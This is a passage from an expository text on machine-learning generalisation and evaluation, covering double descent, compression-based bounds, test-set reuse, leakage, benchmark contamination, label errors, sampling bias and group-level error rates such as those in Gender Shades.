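*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". This warning reflects the usual U-shaped curve, in which test loss first falls as the feasible set grows and better models become available, then rises because of overfitting. Belkin and colleagues continued the curve past the point where the models fit the training data perfectly, and found that test loss fell again. This pattern is called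 *double descent*.

Their clearest experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each model combined fixed, random, wave-like functions of the image, and training chose only their coefficients. As the number of functions grew, test loss followed the usual U and peaked at 10,000 functions, just enough to fit every image. The classifier was useless at the peak, but it improved rapidly with more functions and eventually did better than at the bottom of the U.

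At the peak, essentially one set of coefficients fits every case, however extreme those coefficients are. Beyond the peak, infinitely many sets fit, and the procedure chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose there is a single training case with the answer 10 and d features that all equal 1. The coefficients must add up to 10, and their sum of squares is smallest when each is 10/d. The sum of squares is then 100 with one feature and 1 with a hundred. In a demonstration with ten data points, Belkin and colleagues found that increasing the number of random functions from 40 to 4,000 reduced the size of the coefficients, after scaling, from about 695 to 159 and made the curve visibly smoother.

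A model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well if the fitted function follows the real pattern almost everywhere and departs from it only in narrow spikes at the noisy cases, where new cases seldom fall. Researchers call this *benign overfitting*. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), it can be proved for linear regression, where the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients can come close to the best possible expected loss. The proof requires, roughly, that the inputs have many weak directions of variation over which the noise can spread. Overfitting can also be "tempered", meaning that the predictions are roughly right but noticeably worse than they could have been.

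A small generalisation gap therefore differs from a low expected loss. Suppose 10% of labels are unpredictable, so that even the best model gets 10% of new cases wrong. A model that fits every training label has a sample loss of zero and an expected loss of at least 0.10. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, no valid bound on its gap can be lower than this noise level, however much data there is. Yet its expected loss might be 0.11, which is nearly the best possible.

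Double descent also means that test loss can rise as training cases are added. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows this happening when the number of features stays fixed and the number of cases grows towards it, which moves the model closer to the peak. This does not contradict Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a model fixed in advance, because here each new case changes the model.

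Developers may not often meet the peak in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that suitable regularisation removes it, and note that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet perfectly might take about a billion parameters. Many networks for that task had fewer, so the ordinary U-shaped curve could still apply to them. The estimate is rough, because the Inception network that fitted 95.2% of the random ImageNet labels had only about 24 million parameters. A larger network can also have a lower average loss than a smaller one but make worse predictions for minority groups.

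### Does older theory explain large networks?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the field needed to rethink generalisation. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Wilson accepts that VC dimension cannot explain how these networks generalise, but argues that other results, some decades old, can.

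The simplest of these is a version of the union bound with unequal weights. Before seeing the data, someone gives each model a weight P(θ), with all the weights adding up to no more than 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

R(θ) ≤ R̂(θ) + √((ln(1/P(θ)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

If k models each have weight 1/k, this is the earlier union bound, except that it limits errors in only one direction. With unequal weights, the feasible set can be infinite, and a model with a large weight gets a tighter guarantee. Wilson proposes basing the weight on the size of the file needed to store the model. A model that takes C bits gets a weight of roughly 2^(−C), so models that compress into short files have small penalties.

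At the usual 32 bits per parameter, the small Inception network takes about 53 million bits to store. With the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, this gives a penalty of about 19, which is too large to be informative about a loss that cannot exceed 1. The penalty falls below 1 only if the network is compressed to less than about 18 kilobytes, and at one kilobyte it would be 0.24. Compression on this scale is sometimes possible. Wilson, for example, cites a bound of 16.6%, at 95% confidence, on the CIFAR-10 error rate of a network with millions of parameters.

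The same method correctly gives no guarantee for random labels. Anyone with the photographs and a network that has memorised their labels can recover all 50,000 labels by running the network. Writing down that many random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so the network's file cannot be shorter than that on average, and the penalty exceeds 1. File size therefore distinguishes a network that learned something from one that memorised, while VC dimension gives the same bound for both.

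Wilson also shows that all of this behaviour occurs in models other than neural networks. A polynomial with powers of x up to 150 can fit pure noise. But if the penalty on each coefficient grows with the power of x it multiplies, the same polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve. Wilson calls such a preference a *soft inductive bias*. It keeps every model in the feasible set but strongly favours some of them.

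Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this leaves an explanatory gap. The classical theorems connect the size of a feasible set to its generalisation gap without assuming that simple models are more likely to be true. Wilson's account instead depends on the simplicity of an individual model, which depends on the language used to describe it. A model that is short in one file format could be long in another. The bound is valid for any format chosen in advance, but it is tight only if the models that fit the data are short in that format. The theorem does not explain what it is about real photographs that would let such short models fit them.

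Wilson answers that real data and neural networks both tend toward simplicity, and experiments with both support this. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider this a substantial assumption that needs its own explanation. They suggest that part of the explanation may lie in how people collect and organise datasets, though they do not endorse any particular account. The two sides do not disagree about the mathematics. The older theory provides a sufficient guarantee for a network that has already been trained and compressed, but it does not predict before training that the network will be compressible.

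Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They accept that networks favour simple functions that generalise well, but think that explaining how this happens will require close study of the training process. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that a complete theory of double descent in deep networks "remains elusive", although recent proofs relate harmful and benign overfitting to the number of cases and the signal-to-noise ratio.

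A bound can also be tight without explaining why the original network predicts well. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the kind of compression bound that Wilson relies on. The compressed networks had large training errors, which accounted for most of the bound. The part that measures complexity hardly changed as the number of training cases grew, on either of the image datasets they tried. In their view, the bound mainly measures how well the compression works. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that such a guarantee covers only the compressed copy. For example, a bound for the language model LLaMA2 applied to a version with two bits per parameter and might not hold for the original.

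Other measures of complexity are even less stable. Zhang and Louis trained the same image network with different optimisers, the procedures that adjust the parameters. One popular measure, the path norm, was about 100,000 with one optimiser and about 0.1 with another, while the test error barely changed. They had more success with a measure based on how likely random parameters are to fit the training data. It ranked three image datasets correctly by difficulty, but by design it cannot show the effect of different training procedures.

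Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, propose a measure that needs no data beyond the training set. They divide the training data into blocks, train on the first block, record the log loss on the second, then train on both and record the loss on the third, and so on. They add up these losses and subtract the final model's log loss on the whole training set. The difference had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset with 100 classes. This is partly to be expected, because each block is new to the model when its loss is recorded. A high correlation shows only that the measure and the gap tend to rise together, so a developer could use the measure to compare networks but not to read off the expected loss.

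For language models, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) improves earlier bounds by accounting for how much the loss varies. But such bounds can still be very loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) for GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, while guessing every token at random would give 15.62. A bound that close to random guessing cannot help a developer choose between two good models, so developers estimate expected loss from cases they kept out of training.

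## Checking the estimate on held-out data

*Held-out data* are cases that developers keep out of training. Developers usually divide their cases at random into three parts, for example 80%, 10% and 10%. The program fits the model's parameters on the largest part, the training set. The developer uses the *validation set* to choose between candidate models and to set *hyperparameters*, which are settings that training does not learn, such as the strength of weight decay. The *test set* provides the final score. If nobody has used the test cases for any choice, Hoeffding's inequality applies to that score, however large the feasible set was. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

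### The error bar

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 test questions correctly, so its accuracy p is 0.8. The standard error of this score is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018.

About 95% of random samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the developer should report 80 ± 3.5 points. With 2,000 questions the margin would be 1.8 points, and with 10,000 it would be 0.8.

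A comparison between two models depends on the questions that only one of them gets right. Suppose a second model answers 390 of the same 500 questions correctly. If the first model alone is right on 35 questions and the second alone on 25, the standard error of the difference is about √(35 + 25)/500, and the first model's lead is 2.0 ± 3.0 points. If the split were 15 to 5, both overall scores would be the same, but the lead would be 2.0 ± 1.8 points, which is probably not due to chance.

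When the outcome is rare, the margin of error depends mostly on the number of rare cases. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found that nine gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One published model had an AUC of 0.85. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case (here, the outbreak of a war) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The test data contained only 11 outbreaks, so the 95% interval was wide, from 0.66 to 0.95.

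All these margins account only for chance in which cases end up in the test set. They do not account for errors caused by a test set that the developer has used before, answers that leaked into training, wrong labels, or test cases that differ from the population.

### Reusing the test set

A developer who looks at a test score and changes the model in response has used the test set for training, if only slightly. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this with scoring many models that the developer designed before seeing any score. In that case the union bound applies, and with 500 models and 10,000 test cases, the margin is only 0.022. Suppose instead that the developer learns one yes-or-no fact from each test, such as whether the score improved, and uses it to design the next model. After 500 answers, the developer could have reached any of 2⁵⁰⁰ models. The union bound has to cover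 all of them, so the margin grows to 0.132.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used simulated data to show that errors of that size can occur. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss. No classifier can have an expected accuracy above 50% on such data. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. About 5% of the attributes, or roughly 500, pass this filter by chance. The analyst then let the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations vote on the label.

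This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out cases. Each selected attribute alone would get about 50.6% of those cases right, but 500 such small advantages add up. The advantages exist only in the two samples, and on fresh data the classifier was no better than chance. The mistake is to report the final score on the same held-out data that the analyst used to check each attribute, although that check makes the procedure look careful.

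Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout that controls access to the held-out cases. It compares a model's average on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close (within about 0.04 in their simulation), it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with random noise added. After it has returned a set number of these noisy averages, it stops returning results. In the simulation this kept the analyst from overfitting to the held-out set, but the reported accuracy could be off by as much as four percentage points.

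Real developers seem to do much less damage than the simulated analyst. By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid crowdworkers to pick out those that showed each class. Then they tested existing models on the new images. Here are the results for four models, with the oldest at the bottom.

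| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about one point in either direction. Recht and colleagues doubt that reuse of the test set explains the rest of the drop. If it did, later models should have lost the most on new images, because more years of tuning on the old images would have inflated their scores the most. But they lost slightly less than earlier models. Across all the models, each extra point on the old test set went with 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed.

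Their preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. To test how much the choice of images matters, they built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, keeping only images that a larger share of the crowdworkers had matched to the class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main new set, 3.2 points lower on one of the additional sets and 2.1 points higher on the other. All three new sets had correct labels, so the difference of about 14 points came from an apparently minor decision about which images to include. The experiment does not rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount, since that would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged.

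Competitions on the website Kaggle provide a cleaner test. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, on which competitors can score their models repeatedly, and a private part that decides the winner. A random split should make the two parts equally hard, so a gap between the two scores suggests that repeated scoring led to overfitting on the public part. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the scores in 120 competitions and found little overfitting. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically less than one point of accuracy. Most of the competitions with large gaps had very small test sets or splits that were not random. In one of them, the organisers had split brain recordings from seven people by person.

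Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five datasets to compare choosing hyperparameters on a validation set with choosing them on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set raised average accuracy by between 0.1 and 2.8 points, with the smallest gains on CIFAR-10 and the largest on a language task with under 3,000 examples. When every model was tuned this way, the rankings hardly changed, and the top model on each dataset stayed the same. But when only one model was, it overtook a rival in 18 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. A published score from a model tuned on the test set is therefore a poor baseline for a model tuned on validation data.

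Their developers chose among 30 random settings, which is a mild form of reuse. Building on earlier scores, as Dwork's analyst did, could inflate the result more. But even a search scored on the validation set does not always end on a worse setting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked for searches whose final setting had a better validation score than an earlier one but did worse on new cases. About 60% of searches showed no such loss.

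Evaluating the model on a fresh random sample from the same source directly checks whether reusing the test set has biased the estimate. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests preparing several test sets in advance and, after each round of results, turning the one just used into a validation set.

### Leakage

Reusing a test set gives the developer information about it through the scores. *Leakage* occurs when the model receives information during training or testing that it would not have for a new case. Leakage usually makes the score too high, by an amount that can range from negligible to the model's entire apparent advantage.

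One cause is that the training and test data aren't fully separated. If a clinic fills in missing values using averages over all its records before splitting them, the training data contain information about the test cases. If it copies records of rare diseases to increase their share of the data and then splits the data, copies of the same record can end up in both parts. Choosing input features using the full dataset is the same mistake as in Dwork's simulation.

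Leakage can also come from a feature that gives away the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. The model may have an excellent test score, but it is no help in finding undiagnosed patients.

A third cause is dependence between cases. If the clinic splits its 40 visits at random, the two patients who made 32 of them will almost certainly appear in both the training and test data. A model could then do well by recognising those patients. That is fine if the clinic only wants to predict future visits by the same people, but to estimate how the model will do on new patients, it has to put all of each patient's visits in either the training data or the test data. For forecasts, the test cases should also come from a later period than the training cases.

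Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews of errors in scientific papers that use machine learning. All 22 found leakage, affecting a total of 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In a review of machine learning in law, 156 of 171 papers had such problems. These counts cover only known cases, so they do not show what share of all papers is affected. Reviewers may have looked first at fields where they expected trouble, which would make leakage seem more common than it is. But most of them read only the papers, not the code, so they may have missed further errors.

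The civil-war papers show how much leakage can matter. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models predicted wars better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in only those four, all leakage. After correction, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

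Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form on which researchers must justify how they split the data, each type of feature and the choice of test cases. They report that using it would have revealed the errors in all four papers. But readers cannot verify the answers without the code and data, and a researcher who does not recognise a subtle leak may fill in the form incorrectly.

### Test questions in the training data

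Language models train on huge collections of web pages, which can include the questions in public *benchmarks*, the shared test sets that developers use to compare models. This form of leakage is called *contamination*. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this can happen. A program that collects web pages may download the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. The datasets that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions may also contain similar questions. Some developers may deliberately add test questions to the training data.

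Two recent papers measured different things, so their results can look contradictory. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) measured the share of benchmark questions whose text appears in DCLM-baseline, a large public training corpus. It found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, 16.2% of those in its successor, MMLU-Pro, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) measured the share of corpus rows that overlap with test questions. It found that only 0.13% of the rows in a version of the DCLM corpus shared a run of 13 words with any test question it checked.

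The two percentages have different denominators. In a corpus of 630 million rows, 0.13% is about 800,000 rows, more than enough to contain thousands of test questions. The share of documents that contain test questions will look tiny for almost any large corpus, but how much contamination can raise a score depends on the share of test questions that appear in the corpus.

Developers often report contamination as the share of training documents that match benchmark questions. *FLUX* (2026) found matches in 243 of about 62 million documents, or 0.0004%, but 117 of those documents affected 322 questions from MMLU. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any of its datasets. Its developers scanned for 208 benchmarks and removed the matches for the 18 on which they report results. They acknowledge that their search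 cannot find paraphrased or translated questions, so even a corpus with no matches may be contaminated.

A match does not show that the model memorised the question, or even that the page included the answer. Suppose a model would get 80% of MMLU questions right without having seen them, and exposure raises its accuracy to 95% on the 27.7% that are in the corpus. Its score would be 0.723 × 80 + 0.277 × 95 = 84.2%, which is 4.2 points too high. If exposure had no effect, the score would be accurate.

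A simple check is to score the model again without the matched questions. The result can still mislead if widely copied questions are easier or harder than the others. Removing the matches from the corpus and retraining avoids this problem, but takes a lot of compute for a large model. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* did both with a model of 1.34 billion parameters, and found that contamination did not explain the improvement it had measured from a new way of selecting training data.

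Outsiders usually cannot search a company's training data. They can write new questions after training has finished, but *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy a new benchmark into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, from which it can enter the next model's training data.

### Wrong labels in the test set

A test score measures agreement with the recorded answers, and some of those answers are wrong. If 3.3% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect model scores only 96.7%. An imperfect model's score can be either too low or too high. Suppose a model gets 95% of the correctly labelled cases right. If it also gives the right answer on all the mislabelled cases, it scores 91.9% although its real accuracy is 95.2%. If it has instead learned to reproduce every labelling mistake, it scores 95.2% although its real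 accuracy is 91.9%.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) reported the 3.3% figure in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, after examining ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They used models to flag cases where the recorded label looked improbable, then showed each flagged case to five crowdworkers. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The share of wrong labels averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches, with ImageNet at about 6%.

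These figures are minimums because the crowdworkers saw only the flagged cases. When experts checked a sample of the unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of them, which brings the ImageNet total to nearly 20%. But that total uses a broad definition of error, since in more than half of the problem cases the experts found, the recorded label was correct and so was a second label. The experts would have replaced the label with the model's suggestion in only 3.2% of the unflagged images.

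Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it almost reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. There, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Part of this reversal is automatic, since a prediction that matches the wrong label cannot also match the right one. But the reversal also shows that the networks with the best scores reproduced the labellers' mistakes more often.

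For ImageNet, this affects too few images to change which model is best. It could matter for a company whose data contain more errors. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on correct labels if the share of mislabelled images with a clear correction rose from 2.9% to 9%. The company would not see this in its test results, because ResNet-50 would still score higher on the recorded labels.

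To check for such errors, the developer can have experts relabel a random sample of the test cases without seeing the model's predictions. Reviewing only the cases where the model disagreed with the label takes less work, but it can only raise the model's score, since it misses the cases where the model and the label are wrong in the same way. The relabelled sample also shows when a benchmark has stopped being useful. If 3% of its labels are wrong, a one-point difference between two models that both score about 96% may be due more to label errors than to a difference in how well the models perform.

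### A sample unlike the population

A test set can have perfect labels and no leakage, and still consist of the wrong cases. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the resulting error. Suppose n people out of a population of N respond to a survey, so that the share responding is f = n/N. Let R be 1 for a person who responds and 0 for one who does not, and let Y be the person's answer. Then

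sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between R and Y across the whole population, and σ is the standard deviation of Y. A seminar announcement from Stockholm University describes the three factors as the quality of the data, their quantity and the difficulty of the problem.

The formula follows from writing the sample mean as the population average of R × Y, divided by f. Subtracting the population mean of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y, divided by f. That covariance is the product of ρ, the standard deviation of Y, and the standard deviation of R, which is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula.

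A random sample of m people has an expected squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate:

m = f / ((1 − f)ρ²).

If one person in 1,000 responds and ρ is 0.005, then m = 0.001/(0.999 × 0.000025), or about 40. The formula does not include the size of the population, so a survey with 1,000 respondents in a city of one million and a survey with 300,000 respondents in a country of 300 million are both about as accurate as a random sample of 40 people.

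A correlation of 0.005 is large for an event as rare as responding to this survey. Suppose half the population would answer yes to a question. About 116 in every 100,000 "yes" people would respond, compared with 84 in every 100,000 "no" people, so the survey's estimate would be 58% yes instead of 50%. With 300,000 respondents, the usual error bar would be ±0.2 points, far smaller than the actual error of 8 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If 1% of the population responds and the correlation is still 0.005, the equivalent random sample is about 400 people. Meng reached that figure, a 99.98% reduction in sample size, when applying the formula to polling for the 2016 US presidential election.

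Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination are a real example, because official records later showed how many people had received a first dose. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared two very large surveys with these records. One survey reached about 250,000 Facebook users a week, and by May 2021 it overestimated uptake among US adults by 17 percentage points. The other, by the Census Bureau, had about 75,000 responses a week and was 14 points too high. A random sample of fewer than ten people would typically have estimated uptake at least as accurately as the Facebook survey did.

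*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of that study, agrees that a large survey is no cure-all but objects to summarising its quality in one number. For example, some respondents may misreport their vaccination, and the correlation in Meng's formula is not designed to separate such errors from differences in who responds. The reply also argues that the number does not show whether a survey can track changes over time. This is fair, since a survey that is 14 points too high every week would still show whether uptake was rising. However, the 17-point error would make the survey a poor guide to the level of uptake.

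The same formula applies to a test set if Y is the model's loss on each person. Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong for 20% of the population, and the hospital has records for one person in 1,000. If people the model gets wrong are slightly less likely to have a record, with a correlation of −0.005, the error rate among the recorded patients is 13.7%. Splitting the records at random into training and test sets does not reveal this error in the estimate, because both sets come from the same selected group. With a correlation of +0.005, the estimate would be too high by the same amount, and the hospital cannot tell from the records alone whether its estimate is too low or too high.

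The hospital can reweight its patients to match census figures for age, income or region, but this corrects only for the traits it has measured. A random sample of just 400 people from the whole population would be more informative, because it would estimate the 20% error rate to within about four points, while the hospital's own records are off by more than six, however many there are. Following up people who do not respond is more useful than enlarging this sample, because refusals can bring back the correlation that random selection removed.

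## Breaking the average down by group

Even a perfect estimate of expected loss is a single number for the whole population. If every person belongs to exactly one group, that number is a weighted sum of the *group losses*, where a group loss is the expected loss among the members of one group:

R = Σ π_g R_g.

Here π_g is group g's share of the population and R_g is its group loss. Suppose a model gets 2% of cases wrong in a group that makes up 95% of the population, and 40% wrong in the remaining 5%. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. Cutting the small group's error rate from 40% to 20% would lower the overall error rate by 1 percentage point, about as much as cutting the large group's from 2% to 1%.

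The identity also limits how high a group's loss can be, so a low average rules out a high loss in a large group but not in a small one. Since no group loss is negative, R_g is at most R/π_g. With an average error rate of 3.9%, a group that makes up half the population has an error rate of at most 7.8%, but a group that makes up 5% could have one as high as 78%.

The groups can be places as well as kinds of people. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* compares the accuracy of medical AI with that of clinicians across many evaluations. Overall, the AI models were right in 81.7% of cases and the clinicians in 77.8%. In the country or city where the model was built, the AI was right in 82.9% of cases and the clinicians in 77.3%. Elsewhere, the AI scored 74.1% and the clinicians 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. For a hospital outside the place where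 a model was built, this last comparison is more relevant than the overall one.

### Gender Shades and later tests of face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known breakdown of this kind. It used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. These are the results for Microsoft's program.

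| Group | Share of photographs | Error rate | Points added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 4.4 |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 1.5 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 0.4 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| **All** | | **6.3%** | |

The programs from IBM and the Chinese company Face++ misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen the countries represented in their test set to balance skin types. On a test set with 60% lighter-skinned men, 25% lighter-skinned women, 10% darker-skinned men and 5% darker-skinned women, Microsoft's program would have had an overall error rate of only 2.1%, even with its error rate within each group unchanged.

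Those programs are long out of date. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test later in 2018, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%. Amazon's program, which they had not tested before, misclassified 31% of these women. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove gender prediction from its face service.

Attention has since moved to face matching, where a false match can lead police to the wrong person. In December 2025 the British government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of a program that police use to search their national database. At a low threshold for declaring a match, the program returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The figure for Black people was an average of 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with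 no statistically significant bias and would try it in early 2026. The fewer people of each group the test included, the weaker the evidence that the replacement is unbiased.

### Errors in one direction

A model can also have the same loss in two groups but err in opposite directions. If a clinic's forecasts of appointment length are always five minutes too long for one group of patients and five minutes too short for another, the squared error is 25 in both, but only patients in the second group have rushed appointments. The *mean signed error*, the average of prediction minus truth, is +5 in the first group and −5 in the second.

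Thomas and colleagues invented an example in which ordinary training produces such a gap even though nothing is wrong with the data. An employer wants to predict job applicants' aptitude, Y, from a score, X, for the quality of their résumés. Half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. Aptitude is normally distributed with a mean of 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The résumé score is aptitude plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The employer does not know which group a new applicant belongs to.

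The slope of the best straight line is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Across all applicants, aptitude has a variance of 2, of which 1 comes from differences within the groups and 1 from the difference between them. The noise adds 1 to the variance of X but nothing to the covariance, so the slope is 2/3. The overall means are zero, so the line is 2x/3.

In group A the average résumé score is 1, so the average prediction is 2/3, which is 1/3 below the group's average aptitude. In group B the average prediction is −2/3, which is 1/3 too high. The mean signed errors therefore differ by about 0.67, on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. Yet the expected squared error is 0.667 in both groups, so an auditor who compared only group losses would miss this difference.

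Thomas and colleagues generated 10,000 training sets of 1,000 applicants each and fitted a line to every one. The average gap was again 0.67. They then ruled out the common explanations for such a gap. The groups are the same size, so neither is underrepresented, and the recorded aptitudes are correct. Unlimited data would not remove the gap either, because the fitted line would then be exactly 2x/3.

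They also rule out the restriction to straight lines, on the grounds that 2x/3 has the lowest expected squared error of any function. That is not quite right. An applicant with score x is eˣ times as likely to be in group A as in group B, and averaging the best predictions for the two groups with those odds gives

x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2).

This curve has an expected squared error of about 0.662, slightly lower than the line's. But its gap is about 0.65, so their conclusion that a more flexible model would not remove the gap still holds.

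Thomas and colleagues attribute the gap to the objective itself, because the line with the smallest squared error is not the line with the smallest gap. The two lines differ because the résumé scores are noisy. A very high score is usually due partly to luck, so the prediction that minimizes squared error is pulled back toward the average of all applicants, which is 0. But the average is 1 in group A and −1 in group B, so the predictions are too low on average for group A and too high for group B. If the noise has variance v, the line with the smallest squared error has a gap of 2v/(2 + v), which is 0.22 when v is 0.25, 0.67 when v is 1 and 1.33 when v is 4.

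The gap therefore shrinks when we learn more about each applicant, but not when we only collect records of more applicants. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) describes a related imbalance in the errors of yes-or-no decisions. The imbalance can persist even when the predictions don't take group into account, and it tends to get worse when they are imprecise. The paper calls this "the disparate impact of uncertainty".

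### What it costs to close the gap

In the résumé example, a line with slope s has a gap of 2s − 2, so only a slope of 1 removes the gap. The best line with that slope predicts that aptitude equals the résumé score. Its expected squared error is 1.0, which is 50% higher than before.

If the employer knew each applicant's group, it could predict (x + 1)/2 for group A and (x − 1)/2 for group B. These predictions have no gap and an expected squared error of only 0.5. Thomas and colleagues warn that résumés do not usually state gender or ethnicity, and that separate lines need enough data for each group. In another invented example, with only five people per group in the training data, separate lines produced an average gap of 0.42. Separate lines can also leave a gap if the employer considers an under-prediction worse than an over-prediction of the same size.

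The original gap is not clearly unfair. The line 2x/3 gives applicants of equal aptitude the same prediction on average, regardless of group. It under-predicts applicants with high aptitude in both groups, but group A has more of them. With separate lines, an applicant with an aptitude of 0 gets an average prediction of 0.5 in group A but −0.5 in group B. In the table, both differences are group A minus group B.

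| Prediction | Expected squared error | Difference in mean signed error | Difference in average prediction at equal aptitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x/3 | 0.667 | −0.67 | 0 |
| x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2) | 0.662 | −0.65 | 0 |
| x | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| (x + 1)/2 or (x − 1)/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

On the other hand, among applicants with the same résumé score, those in group A are on average one point more able than those in group B. An employer who uses 2x/3 ignores this, and members of group A can reasonably complain that they have to be better than their predictions. If the employer used separate lines instead, members of group B could complain that they need a better résumé to get the same prediction.

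### Predicting students' grades

Similar gaps occur with real data. Thomas and colleagues used the scores of 43,303 Brazilian students on nine entrance exams to predict their average grades over the first three semesters of university. Three ordinary algorithms (least-squares regression, a neural network and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees) all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, on average. Versions of linear regression with a limit on this gap did much better. The neural network and the random forest can fit curves, so a more flexible feasible set did not remove the gap here either. But nobody knows the true distribution of the students' abilities, so we can't tell from this result whether noisy exam scores caused the gap.

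A university might also want the average prediction to be the same for men and women. This is compatible with equal mean signed errors only if the two groups have the same average grade, which they do not in the Brazilian data. Suppose women's grades average 3.0 and men's average 2.7. If the model's mean signed error is e for both groups, its average predictions are 3.0 + e and 2.7 + e, which differ by 0.3 whatever e is.

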